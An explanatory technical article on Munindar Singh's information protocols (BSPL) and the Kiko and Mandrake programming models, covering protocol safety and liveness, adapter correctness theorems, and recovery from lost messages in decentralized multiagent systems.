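# Munindar P. Singh's programming models for decentralized multiagent applications

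## What is an information protocol, and why write agents from one?

A multiagent system consists of independent programs, called agents, that work together by exchanging messages. In a decentralized system, each agent acts for a different party, such as a buyer, a seller or a bank, and no central program directs them. An information protocol specifies the messages that such agents may send one another. Its rules state what information a sender must already know, and what it must not yet know, when it sends a message.

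Munindar P. Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, introduced this kind of protocol in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (2011), along with a small language for writing such protocols, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). With Samuel H. Christie V, of the same university, and Amit K. Chopra of Lancaster University, he later built programming models on top of it: Mandrake in 2022, Kiko in 2023, and extensions in 2026 to other infrastructures and to agents driven by a language model. The programmer writes the agent's decisions, and a generic adapter keeps the agent's messages within the protocol. If this division of labour works as intended, a decentralized system would be correct and robust by construction, regardless of who wrote its agents.

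A buyer's agent, Bob, cannot see inside the program of a seller's agent, Sally, or force it to reply. The network between them may deliver a message late, out of order, more than once, or not at all. A workflow, which is a single program that calls on each party in turn, would avoid many of these problems, but somebody would have to own it. In *Interaction-Oriented Programming*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2023) also consider workflows incompatible with decentralized decision making.

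The older alternative is a protocol that lists messages in their permitted order. Order is easy to enforce within one program but hard to enforce between two. Bob may send payment before receiving Sally's shipping notice, while Sally sends the notice before receiving the payment. Both of their records are accurate, but they show the two messages in opposite orders. Singh (2025) argues in the course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* that control flow is impossible between autonomous parties because neither controls the other.

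### The Purchase protocol

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) uses a protocol with two roles and four messages. A role is a position that an agent takes on. Here, Bob plays Buyer and Sally plays Seller.

| Message | Sender and receiver | ID (key) | item | price | done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFQ (request for quotes) | Buyer to Seller | out | out | – | – |
| Quote | Seller to Buyer | in | in | out | – |
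| Buy | Buyer to Seller | in | in | in | out |
| Reject | Buyer to Seller | in | – | in | out |

ID, item, price and done are parameters, slots that take a value. If a parameter is marked *in*, the sender must already have its value from an earlier message. If it is marked *out*, the sender must have no value for it yet and sets one by sending the message. If it is marked *nil*, which Purchase does not need, the sender must have no value for it and the message sets none. So Sally cannot quote before it has an item, and its Quote sets the price.

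ID is the key, so each value of ID identifies one enactment, or run, of the protocol. Integrity requires that each parameter have only one value within an enactment, and that this value never change. If Bob's RFQ has ID 10 and item *ball*, a Quote with ID 10 and item *hat* violates integrity. A Quote with ID 11 and item *hat* does not conflict with Bob's RFQ because it belongs to another enactment, though Sally could send it only after receiving an RFQ with ID 11.

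The exact rule comes from Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*. An agent's history *H* is the record of the messages it has sent and received. The agent may send a message *m* with key value *k* if two conditions hold:

1. Every value in *m* agrees with the values that messages in *H* with key *k* give for the same parameters.
2. Each parameter of *m* with the mark *in* already occurs in some message in *H* with key *k*, and no parameter with the mark *out* or *nil* does.

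The sender needs only its own history to apply the rule, so one piece of generic code can check any agent against any protocol. This is the main reason to write agents from a protocol. Kiko also gives the programmer partly filled forms of the messages currently allowed.

Receiving has no such rule, because an agent controls what it sends but not what arrives or when. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) add in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* that if a correctly sent message could be incorrect on arrival, the receiver would enter a corrupted state it could not recover from. Only a network that contained the application's rules could prevent this, by holding the message back.

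In one enactment, Bob starts with an empty history, so it can send only RFQ, which it does with ID 1 and item *bat*. Sally then has an ID and an item but no price, and answers with a Quote at 5. Bob now has values for ID, item and price but not for done, so it can send either Buy or Reject. It sends Buy, setting done to *cool*. Reject now fails the second condition, because done is *out* in Reject and already has a value in Bob's history. Buy and Reject exclude each other because they share this *out* parameter, though no line of the protocol states the exclusion. Since Bob is the sender of both messages, its adapter can enforce the exclusion without coordinating with other agents.

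If a second copy of the RFQ (ID 1, item *bat*) reaches Sally after the Buy, nothing changes, because her history already contains that information. If Bob also sends an RFQ with ID 2 and item *ball*, and it arrives before the first one, Sally can quote on the two in either order because they belong to different enactments.

Messages within an enactment can also arrive out of order without harm. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), Chopra, Christie and Singh describe the Flexible Purchase protocol, in which the buyer may pay at any time after sending its Request and the seller may ship at any time after learning of the order. If the Payment arrives before the Request, the seller can ship at once, because the Payment carries the ID and the item. Kiko can therefore run over UDP, a basic Internet delivery service that guarantees neither order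 nor arrival. A lost message doesn't violate the protocol either, but it may stop the enactment, a problem Mandrake is designed to handle.

### Safety and liveness

The sending rule applies to each agent separately. Whether agents that all follow it reach a coherent result depends on the protocol, and Singh's 2012 paper defines two properties that a protocol needs. Both concern the combined histories of all the roles. This combined record is used to reason about the protocol, and no agent or server stores it.

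A protocol is *safe* if agents that follow the sending rule can never give one parameter two values under the same key. It is *live* if, whatever the agents have sent so far, they can complete the enactment with a finite number of further messages. An enactment is complete when every public parameter of the protocol has a value.

Purchase has both properties. Only Buyer sets item and done, only Seller sets price, and either Buy or Reject completes the run. A variant in the 2012 paper adds a third role, Shipper. When the buyer accepts, the seller sends the shipper an instruction with the address, and the shipper's delivery sets the outcome. Without that instruction, liveness fails. An accepted order can never finish, because the shipper never learns the address and the buyer, having accepted, can no longer reject.

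A live protocol can still stall in practice, because liveness doesn't require agents to send anything. Singh's test for liveness assumes that agents send every message open to them and that the network loses none.

### A price that two parties can set

Purchase would become unsafe if we added a message, WillPay, from Buyer to Seller, with ID and item *in* and price *out*. The buyer could then name a price as well as the seller, which would create a race. *Hands-on Interaction-oriented Programming*, a conference tutorial by Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), uses this race as a warning.

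Bob sends an RFQ with ID 1 and item *fig*. Bob's history then contains an ID and an item but no price, so Bob can send a WillPay, and does so with a price of 10. Sally has received the RFQ but not yet the WillPay, so Sally's history also lacks a price. Sally therefore sends a Quote with a price of 20, which crosses Bob's WillPay in transit.

Each agent has followed the sending rule, but enactment 1 has two prices, 10 and 20. Once the Quote arrives, Bob's history contains both. A new message must agree with everything under its key, and no price can agree with both 10 and 20, so Bob can send neither Buy nor Reject. Stricter local checks would not have helped, because neither agent's history contained a conflicting price when it sent its message. Local checks do catch ordinary mistakes by a single agent, such as Bob sending two RFQs with ID 1, one for a fig and one for jam.

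Conflicting messages from different senders are safe only if an earlier choice by a single role has already ruled one of them out. Singh's 2011 paper contains a protocol that uses *nil* to do this. The buyer, Bob, has two versions of the RFQ, one that sets the price and one in which price is *nil*. The seller, Sally, has two versions of the Quote, one with price *in* and one with price *out*. If Bob sets a price, Sally can only repeat it, but if he sends the *nil* version, only she can set one. Bob can therefore no longer ask first and name a price later. Somebody has to decide that this is acceptable, because an adapter can't.

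A system can be incorrect even if every agent complies with its protocol. The protocol must also be safe, and its designers have to establish that separately.

### Checking a protocol before any agent exists

The check needs only the protocol. Singh's 2012 method turns it into logical clauses about events, such as "Seller sends Quote" or "Buyer learns price", and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the clauses true at once. Some clauses express causality, for example that Seller either never sends Quote or learned the item earlier. Others require the sender to learn the value of an *out* parameter at the instant it sends the message. A further set prevents a role from sending two messages at the same instant.

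To test safety, the tool adds the claim that two competing messages are both sent. For Buy and Reject, this would mean that Buyer learns *done* both when it sends Buy and when it sends Reject, although those two instants must differ. This is a contradiction, so no solution exists and the protocol is safe on this point. For WillPay and Quote, the learning happens in two different agents, so the clauses are consistent and the solver finds a run in which the race occurs. The tool flags the protocol even if both agents would choose the same price, because it ignores actual values and can't see the agents' private reasoning.

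The group's later tool, Tango, examines possible runs directly and saves work by treating runs that differ only in irrelevant ordering as one. Flexible Purchase has 12 complete orderings of its sends and receipts, which Tango reduces to one for checking. Chopra and colleagues also ran Tango on a faulty version in which Shipment and Payment both set the parameter *paid*, the same fault as in the price race. Tango took one or two milliseconds to identify the parameter and print a run that leads to the conflict, in which the buyer sends Request and Payment, and the seller, having received only the Request, sends Shipment. It also found that this version is not live, because no message sets *status* any longer. These protocols have three messages each, so the timings show little about how Tango performs on large ones.

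### How BSPL compares with other protocol languages

In their 2019 evaluation, Chopra and colleagues compared BSPL with four other languages. Scribble is based on session types, a programming-language theory that treats a conversation as a type. Two others, which they label Trace-C and Trace-F, describe a protocol as an algebraic expression over sequences of messages. HAPN, the Hierarchical Agent Protocol Notation, represents a protocol as nested state machines.

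The evaluation uses seven criteria. Three concern information: whether a language can separate concurrent runs of a protocol, keep the values in a run consistent, and support a formal account of what messages mean, such as the commitments they create. Two concern flexibility: whether parties can act concurrently, and whether an agent can take part in several unrelated protocols. The last two are whether the language works when sender and receiver do not synchronize, and whether it works when the network does not preserve message order. The evaluation tests most of these criteria by attempting to write a tiny scenario in each language.

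BSPL fully met all seven criteria. Scribble and the two trace languages fully met only one, working without synchronization, and all other results were partial or failures. In Flexible Purchase, for example, either Payment or Shipment comes first when the protocol is viewed globally, so Scribble and the trace languages need a choice between two orders. Neither party can make that choice alone, so these languages reject the protocol.

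In another scenario, a buyer sends an acceptance to the seller and then tells a bank to pay the seller. The bank's transfer can reach the seller before the acceptance, even if every channel preserves order, because the two messages travel on different channels. The trace languages reject this protocol as well. Scribble handles the problem by making the seller ignore the transfer until the acceptance arrives.

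BSPL's own developers ran this comparison, and their choice of criteria is open to dispute because it follows from the setting for which Singh designed the language. The individual findings are easy to verify, since each rests on a protocol of a few lines, and people behind Scribble and Trace-F gave advice. The developers left out tools, popularity and ease of use. They concede that Scribble and the trace languages might be able to verify a wider range of properties, and that Scribble has implementations in Java and Python. They also acknowledge a drawback of values that never change. A BSPL protocol that allows a price to be revised needs an additional key for the version and a message that closes off further versions.

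Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham designed HAPN in response to a different complaint. In *a new Hierarchical Agent Protocol Notation* (2017), they report that in 20 years of building and teaching agent systems they found protocol design one of the more troublesome parts, largely because of the notations. They wanted a notation that is precise, graphical and simple enough for practising designers. HAPN lets the designer take a global view of the exchange and pretend that messages arrive instantly. They call this view a "convenient fiction" and accept that it lets a designer draw a protocol that no set of separate agents could carry out, so the protocol is checked for this afterwards.

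This is closer to BSPL than the evaluation's scores suggest, since BSPL also permits faulty protocols and relies on a later check. The two differ in which protocols pass the check. A HAPN auction fails if a bid can race against the auctioneer's closing message, and the proposed repair requires every bidder either to bid or to declare that it will not. BSPL needs extra structure only where two messages could both set the same value.

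Winikoff and colleagues see long-term promise in BSPL but do not consider it ready for working software engineers. They also ran a usability experiment, which Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham (2018) summarize in a conference paper of the same title. Participants understood HAPN about as well as two established notations, Agent UML and Statecharts. The experiment did not test BSPL, so the doubts about its usability rest on the researchers' judgement and their own attempts to write protocols in it. In their evaluation, BSPL's developers quote the verdict that BSPL is "more of a core calculus than a usable notation" and largely accept it, pointing to higher-level languages that compile into BSPL. The group has since designed another higher-level language, Langshaw, in which a protocol consists of actions and of who has authority over which information.

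## How does Kiko keep an agent within its protocol?

The programmer of a Kiko agent supplies a short configuration and one or more decision makers, which are Python functions that choose what to send. The configuration names the protocol, the agent in each role and the agents' network addresses. A generic adapter receives and sends messages, keeps the agent's history, works out which messages the protocol currently allows, and checks the decision makers' output. A decision maker receives only forms, which are partly filled messages that the agent may complete and send, and never handles incoming messages.

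### From a quote to a purchase

Suppose Bob has requested quotes for a bat (ID 1) and a ball (ID 2), and Sally's Quote for the bat arrives with a price of 5. BSPL puts no condition on receiving messages, but Kiko checks them on arrival. The Quote must name Bob as its receiver, the values it repeats must agree with Bob's history, and the price it sets must be new to Bob. If a message passes these checks, the adapter adds it to the history; otherwise, the adapter discards it.

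The adapter then updates the forms. It looks only at enactments whose key matches the new message, here ID 1, so it need not search the whole history. For each message that the sending rule now allows Buyer to send, it copies the known values into a form and leaves the *out* parameters blank. Bob now has three forms:

| Form | ID | item | price | done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFQ | blank | blank | – | – |
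| Buy | 1 | bat | 5 | blank |
| Reject | 1 | – | 5 | blank |

Bob has no Buy form for the ball because he does not know its price yet. The RFQ form is always available because he can start another enactment at any time.

Next the adapter calls the decision makers. By default it calls them at every communication event, but a programmer can tie one to another event, such as start-up or a daily signal. Christie and colleagues' decision maker for Bob goes through the Buy forms one by one. If the price is below 20, say 5, it completes the Buy by writing "cool" into *done*. Otherwise it finds the Reject form with the same ID and writes "rejected" there.

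The function contains no command to send. When it returns, the adapter collects the completed forms, checks them, records them in the history and sends them. Because *done* now has a value, both forms for ID 1 disappear.

### All of the messages or none

A second decision maker, which Christie and colleagues call "indecisive", completes both the Buy and Reject forms for the same ID, writing "accepted" in one and "rejected" in the other. Since Buy and Reject exclude each other, the adapter sends neither.

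The adapter treats all the messages that a decision maker completes in one call as a single *emission set*. It sends the set only if the history allows every message in it and no two of the messages exclude each other. Two messages of the same enactment exclude each other if one carries a value for a parameter that is *out* or *nil* in the other. If the set fails this check, the adapter sends none of it. Christie and colleagues argue that picking a subset that works would be arbitrary and might start an enactment that the programmer never intended. Bob therefore gives Sally no answer, and both forms stay available, so the same faulty function will fail again at the next event.

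For a correct program, the set is a convenience. Bob can choose the best combination of gifts from a dozen quotes, then buy those gifts and reject the other quotes in one step. Sally can put a Deliver to the buyer and a Reorder to a supplier into one set, even though they belong to different protocols. The guarantee covers only sending, so the network may still deliver one message and lose the other.

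Forms first appeared before Kiko, in a Java framework that Günay and Chopra describe in *Stellar* (2018), where the programmer writes a handler for each type of incoming message. A buyer's handler for quotes requests an enabled Accept or Reject form with the right ID from the adapter and sends it immediately. Günay and Chopra deliberately give such a buyer the same mistake, so it sends an Accept and then tries to send a Reject. Sending the Accept sets the result, and the request for a Reject form then returns nothing. The buyer complies with the protocol in both systems, but in Stellar the order of the lines in the program determines whether it buys.

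Handlers are also awkward when a decision depends on several messages. A shipper may need an address from the buyer and an item from the seller, and the two messages can arrive in either order. In Stellar, the programmer writes two handlers, and each has to check whether the other message has arrived. In Kiko, the programmer needs just one decision maker for the delivery form, because the form appears only after both values are available.

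### Decisions across enactments and protocols

A decision maker receives the forms from all the agent's current enactments together, including those with other partners and in other protocols. Bob can therefore ask several sellers for the same item and compare their prices. Christie and colleagues give a three-line example that gathers all the Buy forms, finds the one with the lowest price and completes it.

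Those three lines can also make Bob buy more than once. The function has no triggering event of its own, so the adapter calls it whenever a message arrives. If quotes of 12, 9 and 15 come in one after another, Bob buys at 12, because that is the only Buy form available, then at 9, and then at 15. The adapter allows all three purchases because they belong to separate enactments. To avoid this, the programmer would have to delay the decision until the quotes are in, for example with a custom event.

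The programmer must also enforce rules that span two protocols. Bob can use a second protocol, Approval, to ask Alice about each purchase by copying the contents of a Buy form into an Ask message. But the two protocols share no parameters, so Bob's decision makers have to make the Buy wait for Alice's answer.

A protocol can sometimes change without requiring changes to the code that completes an agent's messages. Suppose Seller may send Deliver as soon as it knows the value of *payment*, which comes from Bob's Buy message in the original version. If a new version lets the buyer pay through a bank, Sally receives the value in the bank's Transfer message instead. Her adapter still produces the same Deliver form, so the code that completes it can stay as it is.

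### When the seller withdraws a quote

Christie and colleagues extend Purchase with a Rescind message, which the seller sends to withdraw a quote. Rescind carries the ID, item and price and sets a new parameter, *rescinded*. Buy now marks *rescinded* as *nil*, so Bob may buy only while it has no record of a withdrawal.

Sally must send a Quote before it can send a Rescind, but the Rescind may reach Bob first. Bob then learns the price and the withdrawal at the same time, so its adapter never offers a Buy form, and its decision maker needs no extra code for this case.

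Bob's Buy may also cross Sally's Rescind in transit. Both agents comply, and the protocol is safe on this point, because the two messages set different parameters, *done* and *rescinded*. But the enactment then contains both a purchase and a withdrawal, and the protocol does not specify which one counts.

Under the formal definitions, the adapter discards the delayed Quote when it arrives, even though its price agrees with the one in the Rescind. Quote sets the price, and the check on arrival requires the price to be new to Bob, but the Rescind has already supplied it. Christie and his co-authors do not discuss this odd consequence. Nothing is lost in this example, because the Rescind contained everything in the Quote. But if the Quote also set a delivery date that the Rescind did not repeat, Bob would lose the date.

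This is probably a slip in the definition. In the accompanying text, Christie and colleagues describe a looser rule, under which the adapter rejects only inconsistent messages. The later programming model in *Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025) requires only that shared values agree, so it would accept the late Quote.

### The rules and the three theorems

To prove that the adapter works, Christie and colleagues reduce the system to three rules. Each agent has a history *H*, a mailbox *I* of incoming messages and an outbox *O*. A decision maker is written *d*, and *Q* is the set of forms that the history currently allows.

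| Rule | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recv | m ∈ I, m ∉ H, and m passes the check on arrival | H becomes H ∪ {m} |
| Tx | m is in its sender's O | m enters its receiver's I |
| Decide | Q = enabled(H), T = d(Q), and T passes the check on sending | H becomes H ∪ T, and O becomes O ∪ T |

A message that fails a check triggers no rule, so the history does not change. A lost message is one that Tx never applies to. The condition m ∉ H makes duplicates harmless.

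The theorems compare the state *s* of the running system, which is the set of all its agents' histories, with an enactment *E* of the protocol *P*, which is a set of histories for its roles. An enactment is reachable if it grows from empty histories by permitted events. A role may send any message that the protocol's sending rule allows. It may receive a message that another role has sent, provided the values that the message sets are new to the receiver. Let ℰ(P) be the set of reachable enactments. The state *s* simulates *E*, written s ∼ E, if the same messages appear in both and every further step of the system leads to a state that matches some continuation of *E*.

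1. For every reachable state *s* there is an *E* ∈ ℰ(P) such that s ∼ E. The system can never get into a state that the protocol does not allow.
2. Decide is equivalent to a cheaper rule, Decide₂, which checks only whether the messages in *T* are compatible with one another.
3. For every *E* ∈ ℰ(P) there are decision makers with which the system can reach a state that simulates *E*, if all sent messages arrive. Kiko therefore rules out no behaviour that the protocol permits.

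Christie's dissertation, *Information-based Decentralized Systems* (2022), sketches the proofs. The proof of the first theorem is by induction on the system's steps. At the start, all histories are empty and match the empty enactment. For the inductive case, we assume that the current state matches some enactment *E* and consider the next step.

- Tx changes no history, so the state still matches *E*.
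- Recv adds a message from the mailbox. It can only have got there through Tx, so another agent must have sent it. Since it also passed the check on arrival, its receipt is a permitted event, and adding that event to *E* gives an enactment that matches the new state.
- Decide may add several messages at once, whereas the protocol's enactments grow by one event at a time. But the check on sending ensures that no message in the set blocks another. The proof can therefore add them to *E* singly, in any order, and each is a permitted event when its turn comes.

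The sketch is imprecise in one step, where Christie writes that the check on arrival covers *nil* parameters as well as *out* ones. The check's definition mentions only *out*. The difference matters when Bob's Buy and Sally's Rescind cross in transit, because the Buy requires *rescinded* to be unknown and Sally already knows it. Sally's adapter still accepts the Buy. The dissertation's description of permitted events allows this in words, but the accompanying formula forbids it. The theorem holds if the wording is followed. That is also the sensible reading, because an agent that refused correctly sent messages would defeat the purpose of the protocol.

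According to the second theorem, it is enough to check for conflicts within the set, because the adapter has built each form from the history, the decision maker only fills in blanks, and nothing can change the history in between. This reasoning does not cover forms in which the key is blank. Suppose Bob has used ID 1 for a fig, and a decision maker completes a new RFQ form with ID 1 and item *jam*. The full check compares the new message with the history and rejects it. The check within the set does not use the history, so the message goes out and *item* has two values for ID 1.

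The equivalence therefore also assumes that decision makers give every new enactment a fresh key. Kiko's examples do this by generating random identifiers. In Stellar, the adapter creates the keys, so programmers can't mistakenly reuse one.

### What a compliant agent can still do wrong

The first theorem guarantees compliance with the protocol, even if the protocol is faulty. In the price race, Bob's WillPay at 10 crosses Sally's Quote at 20. Each adapter already has a different price when the other agent's message arrives, so it discards the message. Bob's history now contains only the price of 10, so Bob's adapter offers a Buy form at 10, and Bob completes it. Sally's adapter discards the Buy because 10 disagrees with 20. Bob now has a record of a purchase, while Sally is still waiting for a reply. Every message was compliant, and the state matches a reachable enactment of the faulty protocol,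 so the theorem still holds. Günay and Chopra avoid such cases by considering only safe protocols.

The theorem also does not guarantee that any message will be sent. A decision maker that returns an empty set always passes the check, and the empty enactment is reachable in every protocol, so an agent that never sends a message is compliant. The third theorem does not guarantee messages either, because it shows only that suitable decision makers exist. Christie and colleagues note that a proof about a particular implementation would have to include its decision makers.

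The proof also assumes that every agent follows the three rules. This is a strong assumption between independent parties, since Sally cannot inspect Bob's program. Suppose Bob runs without an adapter and, after its RFQ, sends a Buy at a price of 3 that Sally never quoted. Günay and Chopra list this kind of fabrication among common programming errors. Sally's adapter accepts the Buy because Sally's history contains no price, so nothing in the message conflicts with it. Sally can then no longer send a Quote, because the price already has a value.

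If Sally had quoted 5 beforehand, the adapter would have discarded the Buy. The check on arrival cannot require the receiver to already know every *in* value, because messages from honest agents may arrive out of order. A stricter check could catch the forgery in this protocol, since only Seller sets prices, but Kiko's definition does not include one. An adapter therefore keeps its own agent within the protocol but only partially protects it against other agents.

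In these theorems, "correct" means that the protocol permits an agent's messages, not that the messages are good for anyone. This division of labour is deliberate and useful, but it leaves the quality of the agent's decisions outside the guarantee. In one example from Christie and colleagues, a seller quotes a random price between 20 and 100, and it complies as fully as a seller that knows its costs.

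### Orpheus, and the gaps in Kiko

Orpheus applies the same ideas to Jason, a language in which the programmer describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. A plan for a goal such as sending a quote checks whether the message is enabled, completes it and attempts to send it. As in Kiko, an attempt may contain several messages, and the adapter sends all of them or none.

In the Orpheus paper, Baldoni and colleagues, who include Kiko's three designers, criticize Kiko for computing every enabled message, "somewhat unnecessarily", instead of only those the agent's logic needs. For instance, the function that looks for the cheapest quote needs only Buy forms, but the adapter also prepares forms for RFQ and Reject. The criticism concerns wasted work, not correctness, and Kiko limits the waste by updating only the enactments that a new message affects. Nobody has measured the remaining waste,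 and Baldoni and colleagues leave a comparison of Kiko and Orpheus's performance and code quality to future work.

In Orpheus, a plan must match a message's parameters exactly. If the programmer lists them in a different order, they take the wrong values, and if one is missing, the plan silently never runs. Kiko's decision makers refer to parameters by name, so their order does not matter.

Christie and colleagues acknowledge that Kiko models only messages as events. A quote is naturally a message, but a shipment may be a physical parcel, and an agent has to sense its arrival in some other way. They would like the adapter to record such observations too.

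Kiko also runs its decision makers one at a time. Running them in parallel would use several processors, but then one function might complete a Buy while another, starting from the same history, completes a Reject. The messages within each set would be compatible with one another, so the faster check would pass both sets. To catch the conflict, the adapter would have to compare every set with the latest history before sending it, which could take more time.

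The 2023 paper contains no performance study, so how much time this takes is unknown. The paper calls a comparison with conventional architectures a crucial next step and cites preliminary evidence of high performance from two earlier models, Mandrake and Protocols over Things (a system for networked devices). Both models rely on message handlers, as Stellar does, whereas Kiko's adapter builds forms for decision makers, so their speed is only indirect evidence of Kiko's.

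## How does Mandrake recover when messages are lost?

Kiko does nothing when a message fails to arrive. If the network drops Sally's Quote, Bob never gets a Buy form and the purchase stalls. Mandrake lets agents notice missing messages and recover from the loss.

Applications usually rely on the network to recover lost messages. TCP, the Internet's standard service for reliable delivery, resends each packet until the receiving computer acknowledges it. Mandrake runs over UDP instead, for reasons that go back to a much older debate about networks.

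### Why an acknowledgment is not enough

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark argue that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A version inside the network may improve performance, but it can't replace the one at the ends. Their main example is copying a file between two computers. The network may drop a packet, but a disk may also return bad data, a program may make a copying mistake, or a computer may crash halfway. To catch all of these, the receiving program has to read the finished copy back from its disk and compare its checksum with the original's. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't make the transfer more correct.

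The same reasoning applies to acknowledgments. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, returned one for every message it delivered, but these were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message.

*Mandrake* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2022) gives the example of a patient who sends a complaint to a doctor. A TCP acknowledgment shows that the data reached the doctor's computer, but not that the doctor's agent has processed the complaint or that anyone has written a prescription. TCP also can't resend a message that an agent never sent. Chopra and colleagues describe a seller who has shipped the goods and is still waiting for payment. The seller can't tell whether the network delayed the payment or the buyer never sent it, but sending a reminder is sensible in both cases. Since the reminder also repairs losses in the network,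 they consider TCP's retries unnecessary.

Mandrake defines a fault as a violated expectation, in which an agent expects information from others but does not receive it in time. Application-level fault tolerance means that the agents themselves recover from such faults.

Reliable networks are still useful under the end-to-end argument. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that drops one message in a hundred. If the program checks only the finished file, the expected transfer time grows exponentially with the file's length, so some reliability inside the network is worthwhile. They treat how much to provide as an engineering trade-off based on performance.

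### Who notices a lost message?

Mandrake's running example is the Treatment protocol, in which *Rx* is the prescribed medicine.

| Message | Sender and receiver | sID (key) | symptom | Rx | done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Patient to Doctor | out | out | – | – |
| Reassurance | Doctor to Patient | in | in | nil | out |
| Prescription | Doctor to Pharmacist | in | in | out | nil |
| FilledRx | Pharmacist to Patient | in | – | in | out |

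Doctor either reassures or prescribes. Once it does one, its own history blocks the other, so the protocol is safe even though two different roles can set *done*.

The recovery patterns come from an earlier article, *Bungie* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2020), which presents them informally. *Bungie* gives a rule for deriving expectations from a protocol. An agent expects a message if it is the receiver and already knows the values of the message's keys. For example, after sending a Complaint, Patient knows *sID* and can expect either Reassurance or FilledRx. Doctor and Pharmacist never expect a message, because each can receive only one and doesn't know that the enactment exists until that message arrives.

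Patient's expectation also covers the Prescription, since Pharmacist can't send FilledRx without it. Patient must therefore start any recovery, and the other agents have to cooperate. If no expectation covers a message, it could be lost without any agent noticing, which Christie and colleagues consider a sign of poor design.

The developer sets a timer for how long to wait, such as two business days for filling a prescription, because the protocol doesn't determine this. The agent sends needless reminders if the timer is too short, but a timer that is too long leaves the patient waiting for medicine that nobody is preparing.

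### Remind, checkpoint and continue

Mandrake uses three patterns to recover from lost messages. In *remind*, Patient repeats its complaint to Doctor. In *checkpoint*, Doctor sends Patient a copy of the prescription, which shows Patient how far the enactment has progressed. In *continue*, Patient sends that copy to Pharmacist instead of starting again with Doctor.

Mandrake recovers from lost messages by adding new messages to the protocol. A new message tells the receiver that a recovery is under way, and it can connect roles that had no such link before, as when Patient sends a prescription to Pharmacist. With Bungie, an agent can instead resend the original message, because BSPL tolerates duplicates. The receiver takes the duplicate as a hint that something is missing and resends its own messages that depend on the duplicated one.

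The designer generates these messages by writing an annotation above an existing one. Christie's dissertation lists the results:

| Annotation | Applied to | Messages it adds |
|---|---|---|
| @forward to Doctor | Complaint | Reminder, from Patient to Doctor |
| @remind | Complaint | The same, under the automatic name ComplaintReminder |
| @route via Patient | Prescription | One copy from Doctor to Patient and another from Patient to Pharmacist |
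| @gossip | Prescription | The same two copies, and one from Pharmacist to Patient |

The Reminder marks *sID* and *symptom* as *in* and adds a new key, *rID*, as *out*. The extra key lets Patient send several distinct reminders in one enactment. In the printed output of @route and @gossip, the new identifier is not marked as a key. This must be a misprint, because without the mark Patient could forward the prescription only once.

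A forwarded message only repeats values that its sender knows, so it can't give an old parameter a second value. But it can give a role information that the role would otherwise have learned later or never, and this may enable or block other messages. A designer should therefore check the extended protocol again for safety and liveness.

### Reactors, proactors and policies

A Mandrake agent has the same kind of adapter as a Kiko agent, but the programmer writes message handlers instead of decision makers. A *reactor* is a function that the adapter calls when the agent sends or receives a particular type of message. In one example, Doctor's reactor for Complaint fetches the matching Prescription, sets *Rx* to "aspirin" and sends it. A *proactor* runs on a schedule or when another internal event triggers it. Patient needs one to send the first Complaint, since there is no earlier message to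 react to.

A programmer could write reminders as a proactor too. Christie's version wakes at noon each day and goes through every Complaint in Patient's history. It skips those that already have a Reassurance or FilledRx and sends a reminder with a fresh *rID* for each of the others. Because such code is repetitive and easy to get wrong, Mandrake includes a small policy language. Here is one of Patient's policies, line by line:

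| Part of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| action: remind Pharmacist of Prescription | Patient sends Pharmacist its copy of the prescription |
| after 2 days | The first reminder goes out only after a two-day wait |
| until FilledRx | The reminders stop when FilledRx arrives |
| when: 0 0 * * * | The adapter runs the policy at minute 0 of hour 0, every day |
| max tries: 5 | Patient gives up after five reminders |

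The complete example has three more policies. Doctor forwards each Prescription to Patient immediately after sending it. Patient reminds Doctor of the Complaint every day at noon until it receives a Reassurance or a copy of the Prescription. Pharmacist resends FilledRx when Patient reminds it of the Prescription.

Suppose the network loses FilledRx. Patient already has a copy of the prescription, so after two days it sends the copy to Pharmacist, which sends FilledRx again. If the network had lost the original Prescription instead, Patient's copy would give Pharmacist the *sID* and *Rx* it needs to send FilledRx for the first time.

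These four policies don't cover every loss. If the network loses both the Prescription and the copy for Patient, Patient keeps reminding Doctor of the Complaint. But Doctor's only policy takes effect when it first sends a Prescription, which it has already done, so the reminders don't make it resend. The programmer has to add a rule for this case.

Reminders also create extra work for programmers writing reactors. If a reminder arrives in place of a lost Complaint, Doctor's reactor for Complaint doesn't run, so Doctor needs a second reactor for the reminder. In Kiko, the Prescription form would appear whichever message arrived. Chopra and colleagues consider Kiko the more general and convenient of the two models, but Christie and colleagues leave fault tolerance in Kiko to future work.

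Recovery can fail because Mandrake is limited to five tries. Suppose the network loses a quarter of all messages, independently of one another. A reminder to Pharmacist and the reply both get through with probability 0.75², or about 56 percent, so all five tries fail in about 1.6 percent of cases. At 5 percent loss, they all fail in fewer than one case in 100,000. But if the pharmacy's server is down throughout, every try fails. Mandrake has no theorems like Kiko's to show that a set of policies is sufficient.

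### The message-loss experiment

To test the patterns, Christie and colleagues ran the Treatment protocol on a Linux virtual machine on a laptop. Patient sent 1,000 complaints, checked for missing replies every second and waited at least a second before resending anything. The experiment compared three policies:

- **None:** no agent tries to recover.
- **Retry:** Patient reminds Doctor, and Doctor and Pharmacist resend their own messages when reminded.
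- **Checkpoint:** Doctor also sends Patient a copy of each prescription, and once Patient has it, Patient reminds Pharmacist directly.

There were six configurations: no loss, loss of messages from only Patient, only Doctor or only Pharmacist, loss from both Doctor and Pharmacist, and loss from all three. The loss rates were 1, 5 and 25 percent. Each combination of policy and configuration ran five times, with a 30-second limit that the runs rarely reached.

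Both recovery policies completed the enactments in all the cases shown. Without recovery, the completion rate dropped in line with the combined chance of losing a message. A treatment with a prescription needs three messages, so if every agent loses 25 percent of its messages, we'd expect 0.75³, or about 42 percent, of the enactments to finish. The expected rate is 86 percent at 5 percent loss and 97 percent at 1 percent loss.

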